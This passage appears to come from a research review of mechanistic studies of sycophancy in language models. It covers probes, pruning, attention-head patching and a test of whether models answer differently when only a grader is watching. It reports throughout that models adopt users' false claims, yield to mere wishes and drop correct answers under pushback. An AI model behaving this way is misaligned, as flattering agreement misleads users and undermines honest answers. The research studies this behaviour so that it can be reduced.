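Pandey also uses the logit lens to look for the layer where a model overrides the right answer, comparing cases where the model resisted a wrong opinion with cases where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final size. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the last layer. Pandey takes the early peak to mean that small models compute the right answer and then override it. A gap that was small in the middle layers and grew towards the end would be better evidence, because that pattern should appear if a model favoured the right answer in both kinds of case and abandoned it late when it gave in.

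More persuasive evidence comes from training, which can change how often a model agrees while leaving its internal signal of an error almost unchanged. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which differs only in its post-training, did so 3.5% of the time. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey then trained two small models to disagree with users who were wrong. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, while the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.026.

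### Claims from sources other than the user

Shapira and colleagues present the case that models update their beliefs when they agree with a false claim. The four frontier models they tested followed credible sources more readily than users, and were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer that a lookup tool returned. Most of the models were nearly as likely to adopt the answer when a user reported that the tool had returned it.

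They also tested whether the models agree to please the reader. One prompt told the model that the user would see its answer, and another that only a private grader would. Both said that only factual correctness counted. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, and a separate task confirmed that the models could use the information about who was reading. A model that privately rejected the claim and agreed only to please the user should have stopped agreeing when only the grader would see its answer. The test can't rule out that training on human ratings gave the models a habit of agreeing regardless of who is reading.

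Models that defer less to users also tend to learn less from good sources. Shapira and colleagues measured this on questions that a model had first answered correctly half the time. Where the model had been wrong, the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%.

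Opus may hold its first answers more firmly. To control for that, the researchers compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy, such as an instruction not to be overly agreeable. The drop in following the user correlated with the drop in following reliable sources, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two small open-weight models.

### Pruning a thousand weights

To find out whether the two behaviours share components, Shapira and colleagues removed a few weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss $\ell$, which is higher when the sycophantic reply is less likely:

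$$\Delta = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

They excluded weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to zero, out of billions. The table shows how often each model gave in to the user before and after:

| Form of influence | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer or doubts the right one | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
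| Names a wrong answer after the model has replied | 84.7% → 48.6% | 38.1% → 14.8% |
| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 89.7% → 55.4% | 72.1% → 45.5% |
| Wishes for a wrong answer ("I really want the answer to be B") | 57.7% → 38.7% | 73.6% → 36.0% |

Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed these rates by at most half a point. Other abilities mostly stayed within a few points of their original level. By contrast, a prompt telling Llama to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing cut its rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 62% to 37%.

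None of the 512 examples mentioned a source other than the user, yet pruning also made the models less responsive to experts, reference works and tools. The next table gives the average shift in log-odds towards what the claim suggests, which registers movement even when the answer stays the same:

| Claim | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong answer | 5.59, 3.63 | 16.37, 9.42 |
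| Reliable source states a wrong answer | 6.49, 3.88 | 24.97, 15.91 |
| Reliable source states the right answer | 6.14, 2.86 | 24.86, 18.72 |
| User doubts the right answer | 3.33, 2.97 | 14.05, 8.53 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a reliable source's correction by more than half and the effect of a user's false claim by only about a third, so it weakened useful updating more than sycophancy.

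When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. The overlap was 85% and 70% when they repeated the original selection with new examples, and about 1% when they selected weights for factual recall. Deference to users and responsiveness to sources therefore depend partly on the same weights, but each also depends on many weights that the other does not.

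Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the log-odds, so Llama's shift of 5.59 after a bare "I believe" corresponds to a ratio of about 270. A source that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions justifies a ratio of 27. Llama's shift for reliable sources corresponds to a ratio of about 660, so the model shifted too far in both cases, and only slightly further for reliable sources.

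The results for wishes are a larger problem for the updating account. "I really want the answer to be B" is no evidence for B, but it swayed Llama as often as a stated belief did, and Qwen more often. Shapira and colleagues define updating as any revision in response to the context, so a response to wishes can count as updating, but it does not fit the idea that the model weighs the claim as evidence. The shared weights may simply make a model more likely to pick whichever option the prompt favours. All these measurements cover only the models' outputs, not what the models represent as true.

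### A stated answer and "Are you sure?"

Chen and colleagues traced how a user's opinion influences the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept only the MMLU science questions that the model answered correctly, even after the options' letters were swapped, but got wrong when the user named a particular wrong option. The errors on these questions therefore came from the user's opinion, not from a lack of knowledge.

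Researchers copied hidden states at the last token from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it. In Llama, this began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, although neither answer was visible to the logit lens until after layer 16. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion. Copying hidden states between those runs had no effect until layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves the answer.

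A few early attention heads carry the user's opinion. Replacing the output of four of them with their output from a prompt without the opinion cut Llama's agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Doing the same with ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Switching off a single head in Llama raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the prompt included a wrong opinion and lowered it by at most 6 points when the prompt had no opinion.

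These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer. When Chen and colleagues moved a head's output to an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only a fifth as much as the output of a later head that retrieves the answer. The heads respond to what the user means, since eight of the top ten were also among the top ten when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. They represent which answer the user prefers, which a model can do without accepting that answer.

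Probes on the later heads found the correct answer in the run without the user's opinion and the user's answer in the run with it. This agrees with the decision scores of Wang and colleagues, in which the correct answer was never ahead. In both studies, the opinion seems to redirect retrieval before the correct answer reaches the end of the prompt, rather than override it there.

Llama's base version already contains seven of the ten opinion heads, but instruction tuning more than doubles their average effect, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the right answer. The retrieval heads are almost unchanged. Because the mechanism exists before instruction tuning, it can't have arisen only from rewards for pleasing users, which favours the updating account. The increase suggests that tuning gives the user's opinion extra weight.

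Pushback that names no answer works differently. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of Llama's top ten heads were the same as when the user stated an answer. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was 0.27, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 between different ways of stating an opinion. Several of the new heads strongly encoded the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

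The right answer is present in the heads at the point where the model moves away from it. If the heads represent that answer as true, this would be the clearest case of override. But the model had just given that answer in its previous turn, so the heads could encode it as the model's earlier answer without representing it as true. Repeating the test on questions that the model first got wrong would separate the two explanations.

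Other results also point to a separate mechanism for doubt. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied switches from correct to incorrect answers and found that the most influential heads, in the middle layers, attend disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. Half of the examples that Shapira and colleagues used to select weights involved doubt, yet pruning those weights in Llama reduced the effect of doubt by only 11%, compared with 35% for the effect of a stated wrong answer. In Qwen the reductions were similar, at 39% and 42%, so the separation may depend on the model.

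Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found another difference between models. They compared giving in over a fact with giving in over a matter of opinion, after pushback in both cases. Each dataset had 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it held firm. They trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on both:

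| Probe training and test | Gemma-3-12B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering directions for the two kinds of giving in had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, steering one kind with the other kind's direction worked about as well as steering it with its own. This worked much less well in Llama, where the other kind's direction changed the rate of giving in over opinions by 19 points, compared with 59 points for the opinion direction.

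The probes read the hidden state at the end of the model's reply, so they may partly detect the wording of agreement. Gemma may use similar wording whenever it gives in, whatever the subject. That could explain why Pandey, who compared prompts instead of replies, found nearly perpendicular directions for facts and opinions in every model tested, including a smaller Gemma. Still, because the two models differ, a mechanism found in one can't be assumed to exist in the other.

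### How both accounts could hold

The updating account concerns which kinds of text change the model's answer, while the override account concerns what happens to the information the model already had. Suppose the logits for Paris, London and Rome are 5, 1 and 1, and the user's claim adds 6 to London. London's probability rises to 88%, but Paris is still 55 times as likely as Rome. The claim has gained weight, as in the updating account, and the correct answer is still easy to decode, as in the override account.

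The experiments on small models suggest that the effect also depends on the form of the question. When the prompt asks for an answer, the user's opinion changes what the model retrieves, and the correct answer is barely detectable in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. When the prompt asks "Am I correct?", the model has to assess the claim, and the hidden state at that position does reflect the error. Both results could occur without the model accepting the false claim. The change is also milder than the inversion of factuality scores after some long conversations in which the model appeared to have made the claims itself.

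The accounts do conflict over how the model assesses the user's claim. If the claim works as evidence, the model should represent it as more likely to be true, especially when the source is more reliable. If the model overrides its own assessment, it should represent the claim as equally false whoever makes it, even as agreement rises. Belief dominance scores did depend on the source, but they don't measure which answer the hidden states represent as true. A direct test would apply Pandey's probe for wrong claims only to cases where the model agrees, with the same false claim attributed first to the user and then to increasingly reliable sources.
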